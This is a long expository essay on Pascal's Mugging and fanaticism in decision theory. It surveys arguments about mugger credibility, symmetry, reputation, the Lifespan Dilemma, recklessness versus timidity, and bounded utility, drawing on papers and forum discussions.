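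But she may have no reason to let the probability fall like that. *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* argues against Baumann that the mugger would produce every reward by the same means, magic, so Pascal's belief should depend on whether the mugger has magic and not on how much he promises. In reply, a commenter imagined that Pascal gives one chance in 10^30 that the mugger will keep any promise he makes, and that the mugger then promises an easy card trick. Pascal should now think it quite likely, perhaps 80 per cent, that he will deliver. If the probability can rise that far for a modest promise, it can also fall for an extravagant one.

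The post's author answered that a card trick performed by real magic is still as improbable as ever. Nearly all of the 80 per cent comes from ordinary sleight of hand. This seems right, so anyone who wants the probability to keep falling as the number grows has to show that something other than the magic becomes less likely, and the mugger's honesty is a natural candidate.

### The motive behind a large number

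A contributor to an internet forum separated the two questions, whether such a harm is possible and whether the man is telling the truth, and argued about the second in four steps:

1. The greater the harm, the more likely it is that the mugger is trying to name a greater threat than any competitor.
2. As the harm grows, the probability that he is doing this approaches one.
3. As that probability approaches one, the probability that his claim is true approaches zero.
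4. Once the harm is large enough, the opposite claim, that paying him will cause the harm, is more probable than his own.

If it made sense to pay whoever named the largest number, muggers would compete to name it. A very large number is therefore a sign that the speaker is competing and would name it whether or not it was true. The contributor imagines a tower of threes so tall that a printer needs ten years to print it. Someone who receives the printout should think harm on that scale less probable than if nobody had sent it.

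A mugger who adds that this is the greatest threat his victim will ever face nearly admits that he is in such a competition. That would be a reason to put the likelihood ratio of the rank claim below 1.

Bostrom's mugger concedes that his word isn't conclusive, but thinks it must count at least a little in his favour. Whether it does depends on who is more likely to make such a threat. Suppose a wizard who has real powers and means to use them would threaten a stranger for five dollars with a probability of 0.001, and anyone else would do it with a probability of 0.01. In a world with a thousand wizards and a billion ordinary people, the odds that a given stranger is a wizard are 1 to 1,000,000. On average, one wizard and ten million ordinary people would make the threat. The odds that the man making it is a wizard are therefore 1 to 10,000,000, a tenth of what they were before he spoke.

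The philosophers Hiller and Hasan think the real case is like this. Their paper, *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger* (2023), continues Bostrom's dialogue with new characters, one of whom remarks that a being with such expansive powers would hardly bother with Pascal's wallet. Asking for the wallet is therefore evidence that the mugger lacks those powers. By contrast, a demand for a wallet makes it more likely that the person has a gun, because people who carry guns in alleys demand wallets more often than people who don't.

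Nobody has met enough wizards to know what they want, so the tenfold cut is a guess, though the direction seems plausible.

### How fast the probability has to fall

If the probability of the threat is cut tenfold, the mugger can keep the expected harm the same by threatening ten trillion deaths instead of one trillion.

The four steps seem stronger than a fixed reduction in probability, because the mugger becomes less credible as his number grows. But the third step is only that the probability approaches zero, and it leaves the rate unspecified. Suppose that each zero he adds halves the share of such threats that are honest. Of the people who threaten a million deaths, one in 64 is honest, and of those who threaten 10^30, fewer than one in a billion. The number of deaths multiplied by that share still grows, from 15,625 to about 10^21. Multiplying both results by the same tiny probability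 that the mugger has the power to carry out the threat doesn't change which is larger.

To resist a threat of 3^^^^3 deaths, the victim would need to think that fewer than about one in 3^^^^3 of the people who make it are honest. No knowledge of human motives could support that. Even if she examined all of the roughly 100 billion people who have ever lived and found that all of them would lie about this, she might reasonably put the honest share at one in 100 billion, which is still far too high.

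Even a probability that falls in proportion to the reward can fail if the mugger brings friends. In Hiller and Hasan's dialogue, Pascal gives a promise of *x* days of bliss this probability:

1 / (10^6 × (*x* + 1,000))

Multiplied by *x*, this is always less than a millionth of a day, and the wallet is worth a whole day to him, so he refuses. The mugger then introduces his Boss, who has arranged for 2^*x* other muggers to promise him the same *x* days silently. Pascal gives her story one chance in 1,000 quadrillion, or 10^18. If the promise is for 90 days, the expected return is:

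2^90 × 90 / (10^6 × 1,090) / 10^18 ≈ 102 days

Pascal tries switching to a function that shrinks exponentially. The mugger points out that Pascal was content with the first function until he heard about the Boss, and Pascal admits that his only reason for the new one is that it lets him keep his wallet.

### Harm from refusing and harm from paying

So far the mugger's bad motives have only made his claim less probable, which isn't enough when he can name any number. The fourth step is meant to do the rest. A commenter restated the argument by distinguishing three events:

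| Event | If she refuses | If she pays |
|---|---|---|
| A | no harm | no harm |
| B | the harm happens | no harm |
| C | no harm | the harm happens |

Harm that would happen either way can't affect her choice, so the table leaves it out. If the mugger threatens *N* deaths:

expected deaths averted by paying = *N* × (P(B) − P(C))

As *N* grows, both probabilities shrink. The commenter understood the argument to be that P(C) eventually exceeds P(B), and that paying then does more expected harm than refusing, however large *N* is.

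The contributor who had proposed the four steps accepted this summary but thought most readers had missed why C overtakes B. He compared the threat to a failed search. If we look for evidence of something and find less than we should expect, that counts against it. The mugger prompts his victim to look for reasons to believe him, and she finds only the word of a man with an obvious interest in lying.

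This explains why B becomes less probable relative to A, the event in which nothing happens, but not why B should become less probable than C. If the mugger would say the same thing whatever the truth was, his words are no evidence of whether paying or refusing is more dangerous. For the threat to raise the probability of C relative to B, it has to be more likely to come from someone who will kill if she pays than from someone who will kill if she refuses.

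It is possible to tell such a story. One commenter on *Pascal’s Mugging as an epistemic problem* pointed out that the mugger's offer also draws attention to the possibility that he is an evil tempter. Suppose the victim starts out thinking an honest wizard twice as likely as a tempter. An honest wizard who wants her money has good reason to prove his powers, and would leave out the proof only 10 per cent of the time. A tempter would leave it out half the time. After hearing a threat without any proof, her odds are:

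B : C = 2 × 0.1 : 1 × 0.5 = 2 : 5

C is now the more probable of the two. But if tempters also try hard to be convincing, and leave out the proof only 10 per cent of the time, the odds stay at 2 to 1 and she should pay. The fourth step therefore depends on a theory of how supernatural beings behave, and the contributor doesn't supply one.

Suppose the theory is available and the step succeeds. The victim then assigns a probability of two in ten trillion to B and five in ten trillion to C, and the mugger has threatened 10^18 deaths. By her own estimate, paying him would now cause an expected 300,000 deaths. She would have to refuse, whatever she lost by refusing, which is the reversed problem that Yudkowsky pointed out in 2007.

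Such a policy also leaves her open to manipulation by anyone who understands how she reasons. A man who wants to stop her from giving five dollars to a food bank only has to demand that she give it and threaten 10^18 deaths if she doesn't.

### Many muggers

It seems wrong to pay no matter what or to refuse no matter what. Most people would ignore the threat and decide on ordinary grounds, such as what else they could buy with five dollars. Under the formula above, that makes sense only if P(B) and P(C) are equal, or so close that the difference doesn't matter.

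Hiller and Hasan argue that the probabilities do match. Their "many muggers" reply is modelled on the many-gods objection to Pascal's wager. In their story, a stranger asks about the other people in the alley, one of whom might give Pascal 1,000 quadrillion days of bliss precisely because he turned the mugger down. The mugger protests that this won't happen, but he has already insisted that nothing possible has a probability of zero.

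On their account, the mugger cheats by drawing attention to one remote possibility and leaving out its counterparts. Pascal may set aside a newly noticed possibility if he realizes that his other option carries an equally probable and equally valuable one that he had overlooked. To set aside a whole series of possibilities, he needs to be able to pair each with its own counterpart. The stranger's example is a wallet that grows wings. If Pascal hands it over, it might fly into the mugger's sink, and if he keeps it, it might fly into his own. As far as anyone can tell, these are equally likely.

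The condition means that Pascal can't ignore every small risk. He still worries about the greenhouse gases from his car, because driving is more likely to make the world worse than better. The mugger then tries dividing a large risk into tiny ones. He might knock Pascal out 10 seconds and one quadrillionth of a second from now, or 10 seconds and two quadrillionths, and so on. Each of these is extremely improbable, but each is also less likely if Pascal moves away. No matching risks from moving away offset them, so Pascal quickly steps back.

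A similar test appears in *Does this solve Pascal’s Muggings?*, a post on a forum about effective charity. The post recommends ignoring an argument for one action if the argument supports an incompatible action equally well. For every mugger, there could be an unseen "anti-mugger" who will reward Pascal even more generously for refusing.

Yudkowsky had already denied that such possibilities would cancel exactly. Hiller and Hasan's stranger grants that some may be objectively more likely than others, but he says this doesn't matter because Pascal has no reason to give either side a greater total expected value.

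This is a good answer as long as Pascal has no evidence that favours one possibility over the other. If he had to bet on one toss of a coin that might be biased either way, he would be right to treat heads and tails as equally likely, even though the coin is probably not exactly fair. But if a passer-by tells him that the coin favours heads, he has to decide how much weight to give the remark. He has to make the same decision about the mugger's speech, because nobody has spoken up for the anti-mugger.

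A commenter on *Does this solve Pascal’s Muggings?* made the most of this. Some philosophers hold that testimony is a basic source of evidence, so that a person's saying something is always some reason to believe it. They may well be mistaken, but Pascal shouldn't be completely certain that they are, and so he should give real testimony a slight edge over testimony he has made up. Say he gives their view one chance in a thousand, and on their view the mugger's promise is 1 per cent more probable than its mirror image. If both started at one in 10 quadrillion, the edge is:

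0.001 × 0.01 × 10^−16 = 10^−21

A promise of 10^22 days then has an expected advantage of ten days, and Pascal should hand over his wallet.

Hiller and Hasan can reply that the testimony counts against the mugger, for the reason they gave about beings who don't need wallets. That may well be correct, but it gives up the symmetry. If the mugger's words make bliss from paying less probable than bliss from refusing, the two possibilities no longer cancel, and Pascal has an overwhelming reason to refuse, even if someone he loved needed him to pay.

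The balance also has to be almost exact, because the mugger can magnify any difference by naming a larger harm. Hiller and Hasan accept that if the totals aren't equal, Pascal should perhaps take the offer, as their stranger says.

In ordinary life we do not rely on any such balance. A robber with a gun might shoot only the people who pay him, but we know enough about robbers to think this unlikely, so we hand over the money. It is hard to settle whether this experience tells us anything about wizards, but even a small chance that it does is enough to upset an exact balance.

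### A reputation for paying

*Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* claims that a threat is easy to deal with if one commits in advance to ignoring all blackmail, because muggers choose their victims and gain nothing by threatening someone who will never pay. The paper treats Bostrom's version as harder because his mugger offers a trade, and a person who refuses all blackmail may still want to accept good trades.

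Another forum post imagined a world in which everyone gives in to such threats. Instead of five dollars, the mugger demands that the victim serve the mugger's goals for life or suffer 3^^^^3 units of harm. Anyone can make this threat, so when two people meet, each tries to finish saying it first. If they finish together, the one who named the larger number wins. Someone with a powerful radio transmitter could enslave distant civilizations that happened to decode the message. The safest course might be to build a robot too simple to understand threats, send it into space to broadcast one's own threat, and then commit suicide before anyone else's threat arrived.

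The post's author was thinking of AI systems, and concluded that one that gives in to such threats couldn't be friendly to humanity. The post is persuasive about where paying leads, but it won't change the mind of a victim who decides by adding up expected deaths. The author admitted this when he described an AI that foresees all these consequences and still judges paying to be the lesser evil.

A reputation for paying also makes threats weaker evidence. A participant in another forum discussion noted that someone who is visibly vulnerable to such muggings guarantees that they will happen, and then they stop being evidence of anything. Suppose a real wizard would threaten the victim with a probability of 0.001, whatever her reputation. If everyone knows that she pays, half of all frauds who meet her might threaten her. The likelihood ratio of a threat is then 0.001/0.5, or 1/500, so hearing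 one should reduce her odds that the man is a real wizard by a factor of 500.

The calculation implies that someone who never pays has to refuse threats just when they are most credible. If only one fraud in 100,000 threatens her, the ratio is 0.001/0.00001, or 100. She hears very few threats, but each is 50,000 times stronger evidence than it would be for a woman who always pays.

She can still defend the policy as a whole. If real wizards want money too, her reputation for refusing will deter them from threatening her. But some wizards might not care about her reputation, and would carry out the threat when she refused. If she uses expected utility to choose between a policy of paying and a policy of refusing, she must again multiply a difference between tiny probabilities by an enormous number of lives, so committing to refuse doesn't solve the problem.

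*Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell 2022) examines a more modest policy, in which Pascal plans ahead for his own mistakes. Suppose half of the muggers he might meet have a 10^−16 chance of being honest and the other half a 10^−20 chance, but he can't tell them apart and guesses at random. Each mugger asks for Pascal's estimate and offers just enough to make the deal look 50 per cent better than fair. Whatever Pascal guesses, the true average chance that a mugger is honest is about 5 × 10^−17.

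| Pascal's estimate | Days offered | Expected days, judged in advance |
|---|---|---|
| 10^−16 | 1.5 × 10^16 | about 0.75 |
| 10^−20 | 1.5 × 10^20 | about 7,500 |

The wallet is worth one day. Pascal should therefore plan to refuse the mugger who seems relatively honest and pay the one who seems a worse liar, because he has probably underestimated the second man, who has offered more to make up for it. In Russell's dialogue, Pascal finds this bizarre, and his friend agrees that it isn't reassuring.

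Russell also gives a reason for expecting estimates of tiny probabilities to be too high. If someone is equally likely to be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, a true value of 10^−15 will sometimes look like 10^−16 and sometimes like 10^−14. These three figures average 3.7 × 10^−15, nearly four times the true value. A cautious planner should therefore lower such estimates. But the reduction is always finite, so the planner will still accept a sufficiently extravagant offer.

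### Dangers nobody has threatened

*Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* is about the general problem of tiny probabilities and vast stakes, and it sets aside the mugger entirely. Any argument that depends on catching a liar is irrelevant to that problem. A meteor, for example, has no motives, so its size isn't meant to impress anyone, and its victims' reputation for standing firm won't stop it.

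Symmetry can still help when there is no speaker, as in the earlier example of typing QWERTYUIOP. The many-muggers reply is strongest in such cases, because there is no testimony to make one outcome more likely than its opposite.

Asking for more information can also help when the danger is certain but the remedy isn't. *Does this solve Pascal's Muggings?* describes a prophetess who has made a hundred precise and varied predictions, all of them correct. She now predicts that her country will probably explode. She adds that if everyone stamps their left foot at the same moment, this will either save the country or destroy it at once, but she doesn't say which. Her honesty isn't in doubt, but there is as much reason to stay still as to stamp, so the sensible thing is to ask her more questions.

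Suppose a meteor impact would prevent 10^20 future lives, and five dollars spent on a telescope lowers its probability by one in 10^15. The expected gain is 100,000 lives. Telescopes might conceivably attract meteors, but everything we know about physics makes that far less likely than their helping us find meteors, so the two possibilities don't cancel. Hiller and Hasan say their argument answers worries about tiny risks to future people only where those risks really are symmetrical, although they believe some of them are.

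The victim usually hears about the meteor from someone else, and he may be raising money for a telescope. She should be as suspicious of his figures as of the mugger's, and ask whether he would have quoted them if they were false. But she can check the orbit herself, after which his motives no longer matter.

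## 2009 to 2024: what it costs to stop at some step of an escalating series

Someone who has checked the meteor's orbit no longer needs to worry that the threat is a lie, but she still has to weigh a tiny probability against an enormous harm. Philosophers study that choice using series of offers with undisputed probabilities, in which each offer looks better than the one before it but the last looks absurd.

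### The Lifespan Dilemma

Yudkowsky devised such a series in 2009, building on an argument by Wei Dai. A woman has an 80 per cent chance of living for 10^(10^10) years and a 20 per cent chance of dying within the hour. Omega, an all-powerful being that keeps its word, offers to extend the lifespan to 10^(10^(10^10)) years, a number with as many zeros as there were years in the old lifespan. To accept, she pays a penny and gives up a millionth of her chance of survival, which falls from 80 per cent to 79.99992 per cent.

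She accepts, and Omega offers another trade of the same kind, this time for free. After about 2.3 billion trades, she has one chance in 10^1000 of living for a number of years written as a tower of 2,302,360,800 tens, and will otherwise die within the hour. When she complains, Omega sells her the original gamble back for another penny.

*Lifespan Dilemma* (2013), a wiki entry by steven0461 and Yudkowsky, compares the first gamble in the series with the last. Most people prefer the first, however long a life the last one promises. But to avoid ending up with the last gamble, they have to turn down one of the trades along the way, even though every trade is very favorable. Valuing each extra year less than the one before doesn't help much. Even if utility is only the logarithm of lifespan, the first trade raises it from 10 billion to 10^(10^10).

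For threats, the series runs the other way. Suppose the woman has one chance in 10^1000 of suffering torment for that same tower of years, and will otherwise go free. Omega offers to take one ten off the tower if she lets the torment become about a millionth more likely. If she refuses, she risks an incomparably longer torment to avoid a minute increase in its probability. But if she accepts every such offer, she goes from almost perfect safety to an 80 per cent chance of 10^(10^10) years of torment.

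### Fifty thousand deals

The numbers grow more slowly in the paradox that Beckstead and Thomas published in *Noûs* (online in 2023, in print in June 2024). God gives a dying woman a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket for ten years that works only with probability 0.999. He keeps offering swaps, and each one multiplies the years by 10 and the probability by 0.999.

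| Swaps accepted | Years of life | Probability of getting them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.999 |
| 100 | 10^100 | about 0.905 |
| 1,000 | 10^1,000 | about 0.37 |
| 10,000 | 10^10,000 | about 1 in 22,000 |
| 50,000 | 10^50,000 | about 1 in 5 × 10^21 |

Each swap makes the expected number of years 9.99 times greater, so a woman who goes by expected years takes all 50,000 and dies that night. From this Beckstead and Thomas argue that every theory for ranking gambles has at least one of the following features:

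- Recklessness: for any finite payoff and any positive probability, however small, there is a larger finite payoff that is better to have at that probability than the original payoff for certain. This is nearly the same as fanaticism.
- Timidity: for some payoffs, no increase in size can make up for a slight fall in probability, however strictly one defines "slight".
- Non-transitivity: one gamble can be better than a second, and the second better than a third, without the first being better than the third.

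The proof starts with any certain payoff. If timidity is false, some larger payoff always makes a slightly lower probability worth accepting, so repeated trades can lower the probability to any level above zero, and each gamble is better than the one before. If "better than" is transitive, the last gamble is better than the certain payoff, which is recklessness. The probability can't get stuck just above some level, such as one in a million, because once it is close enough, one more slight reduction takes it below that level.

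Suppose that threat number *n* would kill 10^*n* people and has a probability of 0.999^*n*. Threat 0 is one certain death, and almost anyone would pay five dollars to prevent it. Each later threat seems worse than the one before, since it would kill ten times as many people and is hardly less likely. By transitivity, preventing threat 50,000 is also worth five dollars, although that threat will almost certainly never happen. A victim who would still pay however small the probability becomes is reckless about harms. If she instead thinks that a slight fall in probability sometimes makes up for any increase in the number of deaths, she is timid about harms.

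Some sacrifices to prevent unlikely harms are plainly sensible. In *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, Russell (2021) describes Kayla, whose cough is probably just an allergy, but who stays away from her mother's birthday celebration in case she gives her grandfather COVID-19. She is probably disappointing her mother for nothing, but hardly anyone would call her a fanatic. It is much harder to say how unlikely a harm must be before such a sacrifice stops making sense.

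### The price of stopping

Beckstead and Thomas argue against timidity by imagining a mechanism that saves lives, and the argument can be adapted to threats. Suppose a machine has a 10 per cent chance of killing 1,000 people. Someone alters it so that it has a 9.9 per cent chance of killing 10,000 and a 0.1 per cent chance of killing 999, which is surely worse. Each further alteration keeps these probabilities but multiplies the larger death toll by ten and reduces the smaller by one. After a thousand alterations, the machine has a 9.9 per cent chance of killing 10^1,003 people and otherwise kills nobody.

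A timid person who says that 1,000 deaths at 10 per cent are at least as bad as any number of deaths at 9.9 per cent has to deny that one of the alterations made things worse. She must think that sparing one person in an unlikely case makes up for killing ten people in a case 99 times as likely.

Timidity about harms also leads to strange risk-taking. If badness has a limit, 10^10 years of torment may already be almost as bad as anything can be. Suppose a coin toss will give someone either 10^10 years of torment or an hour of pleasure. She can add one second to the pleasure if she also lengthens the torment to 10^80 years. If she is timid about harms, the extra torment may matter less to her than the extra second, and then she should accept the trade. Beckstead and Thomas give a corresponding example with happy years, where timidity makes a person absurdly cautious. They find timidity even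 less plausible for harms than for goods.

Timidity doesn't always prevent betting on long shots either. In another of their examples, everyone in Utopia lives extremely well, and historians have good evidence that people always have, but they can't rule out a conspiracy to hide a horrible past. The Utopians can either benefit everyone alive modestly if the official history is true, or benefit a few people if the conspiracy theory is true. If value has an upper limit and the official history is true, the world is already so close to that limit that benefiting everyone adds almost no value. The Utopians may therefore have to bet on the conspiracy theory.

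### Ancient Egypt and ancient India

In *In defense of fanaticism*, Wilkinson (2022) aims to defend fanaticism with arguments that work even for people who reject expected value theory. In his main example, a donor can spend 2,000 dollars on bednets that will certainly prevent one death from malaria, or on research into computing with positronium, an exotic form of matter. The research has a tiny chance of allowing infinitely many blissful lives in the distant future. Expected value theory favours the research even if that chance is one in 10^100 and the bednets would save a billion people. The same is true if the number of blissful lives is finite but large enough.

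Wilkinson shares the intuition that paying the mugger is wrong, but he doesn't trust it, because people are bad at judging small probabilities. Jurors were just as willing to convict on fingerprint evidence with a one in 100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a one in a million chance. Many respondents considered an operation with a 1 per cent risk of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk. If people tend to treat small risks as nothing, they may be doing the same with the mugger's threat. This weakens the intuition against paying him, but it doesn't provide a reason to pay.

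His positive case is that anyone who rejects fanaticism must turn down trades like the devil's. She must also either rank choices with the same structure differently or let minute differences in probability have absurdly large effects. For example, the ranking changes if the badness of *N* deaths is 1,000 × *N* / (*N* + 1,000), which levels off as *N* grows. On this scale, one certain death is less bad than a 1 per cent chance of 1,000 deaths (about 1 against 5). But if we multiply both numbers of deaths by 1,000, the certain deaths are far worse (500 against about 10).

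The arguments that Wilkinson considers most powerful concern events that the choice can't affect. Derek Parfit had objected to some moral theories because they made present decisions depend on how well the ancient Egyptians lived, and Wilkinson turns an updated version of this objection against people who reject fanaticism. Beckstead and Thomas make much the same argument with other galaxies. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a plague will kill a billion people in a distant galaxy, whatever the victim does. She faces one of two threats nearer home:

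| Total deaths | Probability 10 per cent | Probability 1 in 10 trillion | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plague alone | 1 billion | 0 | 0 |
| Plague and small threat | 1 billion | 1 billion | 0 |
| Plague and large threat | 1 billion + 10^21 | 0 | 0 |

The large threat would kill a trillion times as many people as the small one, and is a trillion times as likely. But we can also read the table as a choice between a billion deaths at very slightly over 10 per cent and many more deaths at exactly 10 per cent. If this is one of the points where the victim is timid, she thinks no increase in deaths makes up for the slight fall in probability. She therefore considers the large threat no worse than the small one, solely because of a plague in another galaxy.

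She might insist that faraway events make no difference to her. Wilkinson answers with the Indology Objection, named after the study of India's past. Suppose, to take an invented example, that she prefers saving one life for certain to a one-in-a-million chance of saving 10 million, and would prefer it whatever she knew about ancient India. She doesn't know how good or bad life there was. We can measure its total value in lives saved, as a whole number that may be positive or negative. Suppose that zero is the most likely total, and that each step away from zero is one ten-millionth less likely than the step before.

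For any target we set for the total value of the world, saving one life for certain makes the difference only if the world would otherwise fall exactly one short. The gamble has a one-in-a-million chance of making the difference if the world would otherwise fall short by one to 10 million. A shortfall in that range is at least 6.3 million times as likely as a shortfall of exactly one, so the gamble adds at least 6.3 times as much to the chance of reaching the target as saving the one life does.

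If one option is more likely than another to reach any given target, it is surely better. Even most critics of expected utility accept this principle, called stochastic dominance. She should therefore take the gamble. But she knows that if she read a complete history of ancient India, she would prefer to save the one life, whatever she learned from it.

### Russell's reply

Russell thinks these arguments prove too much, because fanatics can't consistently accept the principles behind them either. The argument about galaxies relies on separability, the principle that adding the same distant prospect to two options never changes which is better. His counterexample starts with lottery W, a St Petersburg game that produces happy people instead of dollars.

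A separate bonus coin determines the results of two more lotteries, X and Y. If it lands heads, X produces one happy person and Y produces one fewer than twice the number in W. If it lands tails, X and Y swap results.

| Bonus coin, and toss on which the other coin lands heads | W | X | Y | X and Y together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, first | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Heads, second | 4 | 1 | 7 | 8 |
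| Heads, third | 8 | 1 | 15 | 16 |
| Tails, first | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Tails, second | 4 | 7 | 1 | 8 |
| Tails, third | 8 | 15 | 1 | 16 |

Taken alone, X gives a half chance of 1 person, a quarter chance of 3, an eighth chance of 7 and so on. W gives one more person at each of these probabilities, so it is better than X by stochastic dominance. W is better than Y for the same reason. By separability, W here and a copy of W in a distant galaxy should then be better than X here and Y there. But X and Y together always produce twice as many people as W, so the two combinations produce the same number of people whatever happens. If only the number of happy people matters, we have to give up separability.

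The Indology Objection relies on the principle that people should choose now as they know they would choose after learning more. Fanatics have similar trouble with this principle. Suppose a fanatic can play either of two independent St Petersburg games with prizes in utility. If she learned the first game's prize, she would rather play the second, however large that finite prize was. She should therefore prefer the second game now, but by the same reasoning she should also prefer the first to the second.

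None of this refutes fanaticism. Russell finds that weaker versions of both principles support it again when combined with stronger assumptions elsewhere. He doesn't claim to know whether fanaticism is true, and says all the consistent positions are very strange. His reply still helps a victim who refuses to pay. If a fanatic tells her that her choices depend absurdly on the Egyptians, she can answer that he has to limit separability too. The fanatic may still say that her exceptions are worse than his, because hers can arise with finitely many possible outcomes and his need infinitely many.

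### The price of going on

Under recklessness, one can construct a gamble that is better than each of its possible results. Beckstead and Thomas start with any payoff and choose a second so large that a half chance of it is better than the first for certain. They choose a third so large that a quarter chance of it is better than the second for certain, and so on. The gamble offers a half chance of the second payoff, a quarter chance of the third, and so on forever. In the version for threats, the gamble is worse than any harm it could cause, so the victim would be relieved to learn the result, however many deaths it involved.

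In *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities*, Christiano (2022) derives a contradiction from similar gambles. Unlike de Blanc's theorem, his proof needs no particular prior, or even a utility function. Stated for harms, its three principles are that no gamble is worse than itself, that there is an endless list of harms each more than twice as bad as the last, and that replacing every possible result of a gamble with something worse makes the gamble worse.

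The list could be 1 death, 3 deaths, 9 deaths and so on, if every death counts in full. Now take the following gamble and replace each result with the toss of a fair coin:

| Original result | Probability | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody dies | 1/2 | nobody or 1 person dies |
| 1 death | 1/4 | nobody or 3 people die |
| 3 deaths | 1/8 | nobody or 9 people die |
| 9 deaths | 1/16 | nobody or 27 people die |
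| … | … | … |

Each replacement is worse than the outcome it replaces. For instance, an even chance of three deaths is worse than one certain death. But in the new gamble the chance that nobody dies is ½ × (½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …) = ½, the chance of one death is ½ × ½ = ¼, the chance of three is ½ × ¼ = ⅛, and so on. These are the same probabilities as in the original gamble, so the gamble is worse than itself.

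If outcomes can be both arbitrarily good and arbitrarily bad, an even weaker principle fails. Suppose a gamble saves 1 life with probability ½, kills 3 people with probability ¼, saves 9 with probability ⅛, kills 27 with probability 1/16, and so on. If we pair the first result with the second, the third with the fourth, and so on, every pair is bad on balance. If we instead leave the first result by itself and pair the second with the third, the fourth with the fifth, and so on, the first result is good and every pair is good on balance. The gamble therefore seems both worse and better than doing nothing.

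A commenter on a follow-up post objected that every theory gives odd results for St Petersburg-style games. Christiano answered that these preferences are inconsistent, not just odd. He thinks the easiest solution is to give up unbounded utilities, though he admits that people can't simply decide how they feel about extreme outcomes. He suggests that people who can't give up unbounded utilities stop trying to rank gambles by probabilities at all.

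One could also consider only gambles with finitely many possible results. Christiano doubts this is workable, because if he might face infinitely many decisions in his life, then his parents' choice of how to raise him had infinitely many possible results. The restriction also wouldn't exclude the devil's 50,000 tickets, since each has only two possible results.

The reckless also become obsessed with infinity. If a tiny chance of some huge finite payoff is better than any modest certainty, the same chance of an infinite payoff must be better still. Beckstead and Thomas imagine our descendants choosing between building a utopia and looking for a way to achieve infinite value, which the descendants think is almost certainly impossible. If the descendants are obsessed with infinity, they keep looking as long as they have any doubt that it is impossible, and they never build the utopia.

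Being unsure about recklessness may be enough to make a person reckless. Suppose she gives some weight, say 0.001, to the view that every death counts in full, and the rest to a view on which badness levels off at 1,000. If she combines them by expected utility, and prefers an option whenever one view ranks it higher and the other doesn't rank it lower, her own scale is a weighted sum of the two. A trillion deaths then score about a billion. The sum has no limit, so she is reckless. Beckstead and Thomas note that she could avoid this by following only the view she thinks most likely, but she would then ignore the others completely.

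Escaping both recklessness and timidity requires giving up transitivity, which can lose money, as Omega has already shown. The woman with the long lifespan preferred each new gamble to the one before, but preferred the original to the final one. She paid two pennies to end up where she began, and Omega could repeat the process.

### Refusing the hundredth threat

Suppose a victim says she would have paid five dollars to stop threat 99, which has a probability of about 0.906, but refuses to pay to stop threat 100, which has a probability of about 0.905. She thinks paying is better than facing threat 99 but worse than facing threat 100. If her preferences are transitive, she would rather face threat 100 than threat 99, even though threat 100 would kill ten times as many people and is only 0.1 per cent less likely. The same follows if both probabilities are a trillion times smaller, as they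 might be when the threats come from a mugger.

Her refusal makes her timid only if no number of deaths at the lower probability would change her mind. She might refuse to pay when the threat is ten times as many deaths at that probability but pay when it is a thousand times as many, in which case the mugger only has to take larger steps.

Her best defence is that the probability fell by much more than 0.1 per cent. The devil's offer stipulates that figure, but a mugger can't dictate how far she believes him. If every death counts in full, her change of mind makes sense only if the hundredth threat is less than a tenth as credible as the ninety-ninth. For example, she might value a life at five million dollars, so she would pay five dollars to avert more than a millionth of an expected death. If she gives the threat of 10^99 deaths a probability of 2 × 10^−105, the expected toll is two millionths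 of a death, and she pays. If the threat of 10^100 deaths is a hundred times less probable, the expected toll is a fifth of a millionth, and she refuses. She would need a reason for such a sharp drop at that particular step. A leverage penalty makes the larger threat exactly a tenth as probable, so under it she would pay in both cases or in neither.

If badness has a limit, she can go from paying to refusing without a sharp drop in what stopping a threat is worth to her. Suppose 10^99 deaths are practically as bad as anything can be, and stopping threat 99 is worth 5.002 dollars to her. Threat 100 is no worse on her scale and 0.1 per cent less likely, so stopping it is worth 4.997 dollars. At a price of 5 dollars, she pays to stop threat 99 but not threat 100, and in both cases the opposite choice would have cost her less than a third of a cent. Her stopping point is therefore less arbitrary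 than it looks, but to have one she must believe that killing ten times as many people is hardly any worse.

She could also take back what she said about threat 99. But then the mugger can ask about threat 98, and so on down to threat 0, which is a certain death that she could prevent for five dollars. If he starts with something less certain, she can refuse from the beginning. But if no number of deaths at those odds would make her pay, she isn't reckless, so she must still be timid or give up transitivity.

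Finally, she might decline to say which option is better. Tarsney, in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, argues that a blanket refusal to gamble on tiny chances conflicts with three principles: preferences should not run in a circle, a minimal form of dominance holds, and for every outcome there could be a better one and a worse one. He suggests that people who dislike fanaticism should leave some of these choices unranked. To have no preference between paying and refusing at the hundredth threat, she must also leave threats 99 and 100 unranked, although threat 100 would kill ten times as many people and is almost exactly as likely. If she would pay to stop threat 99 and thinks threat 100 is worse, it follows that she should pay again.

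## Up to 2026: limits on utility and on how small a probability counts

steven0461 and Yudkowsky conclude that anyone who rejects the Lifespan Dilemma seems to need either a bounded utility function or some rule other than expected utility. The same two changes stop a mugger from escalating. If there is a limit to how bad a harm can be, larger numbers eventually add nothing to his threat. If there is a limit to how small a probability can be and still count, the victim can dismiss the threat without looking at the number. Both changes make her timid in Beckstead and Thomas's sense, so she has to accept some of the odd trade-offs they found.

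### A maximum harm

Suppose five dollars are worth one unit to the victim, and no harm can be worse than 10^15 units. If she gives a threat probability *p*, she loses at most *p* × 10^15 expected units by refusing, whatever the mugger says. At a probability of 10^−20, that is 0.00001 units, or 0.005 cents, so she keeps her money. At 10^−6, it can be as much as a billion units, so she pays. A commenter on *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* pointed out that the limit caps what the mugger can offer but doesn't prevent the mugging, since for any probability there is still some price she would pay.

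We can see what happens near the limit by giving *N* deaths a score of 10^15 × *N* / (*N* + 10^9). A single death then scores almost exactly a million units, or five million dollars. If the victim thinks the threat has one chance in 10^10 of being real, its expected cost in dollars is:

| Deaths threatened | Score, as a share of the limit | Expected cost of refusing |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | about 0.1 per cent | about $500 |
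| 1,000,000,000 | 50 per cent | $250,000 |
| 10^12 | about 99.9 per cent | about $499,500 |
| 10^15 | about 99.9999 per cent | about $499,999.50 |
| 10^100 | just under 100 per cent | just under $500,000 |

Once the mugger has threatened a trillion deaths, he can add only about 500 dollars to the expected cost by naming a larger number.

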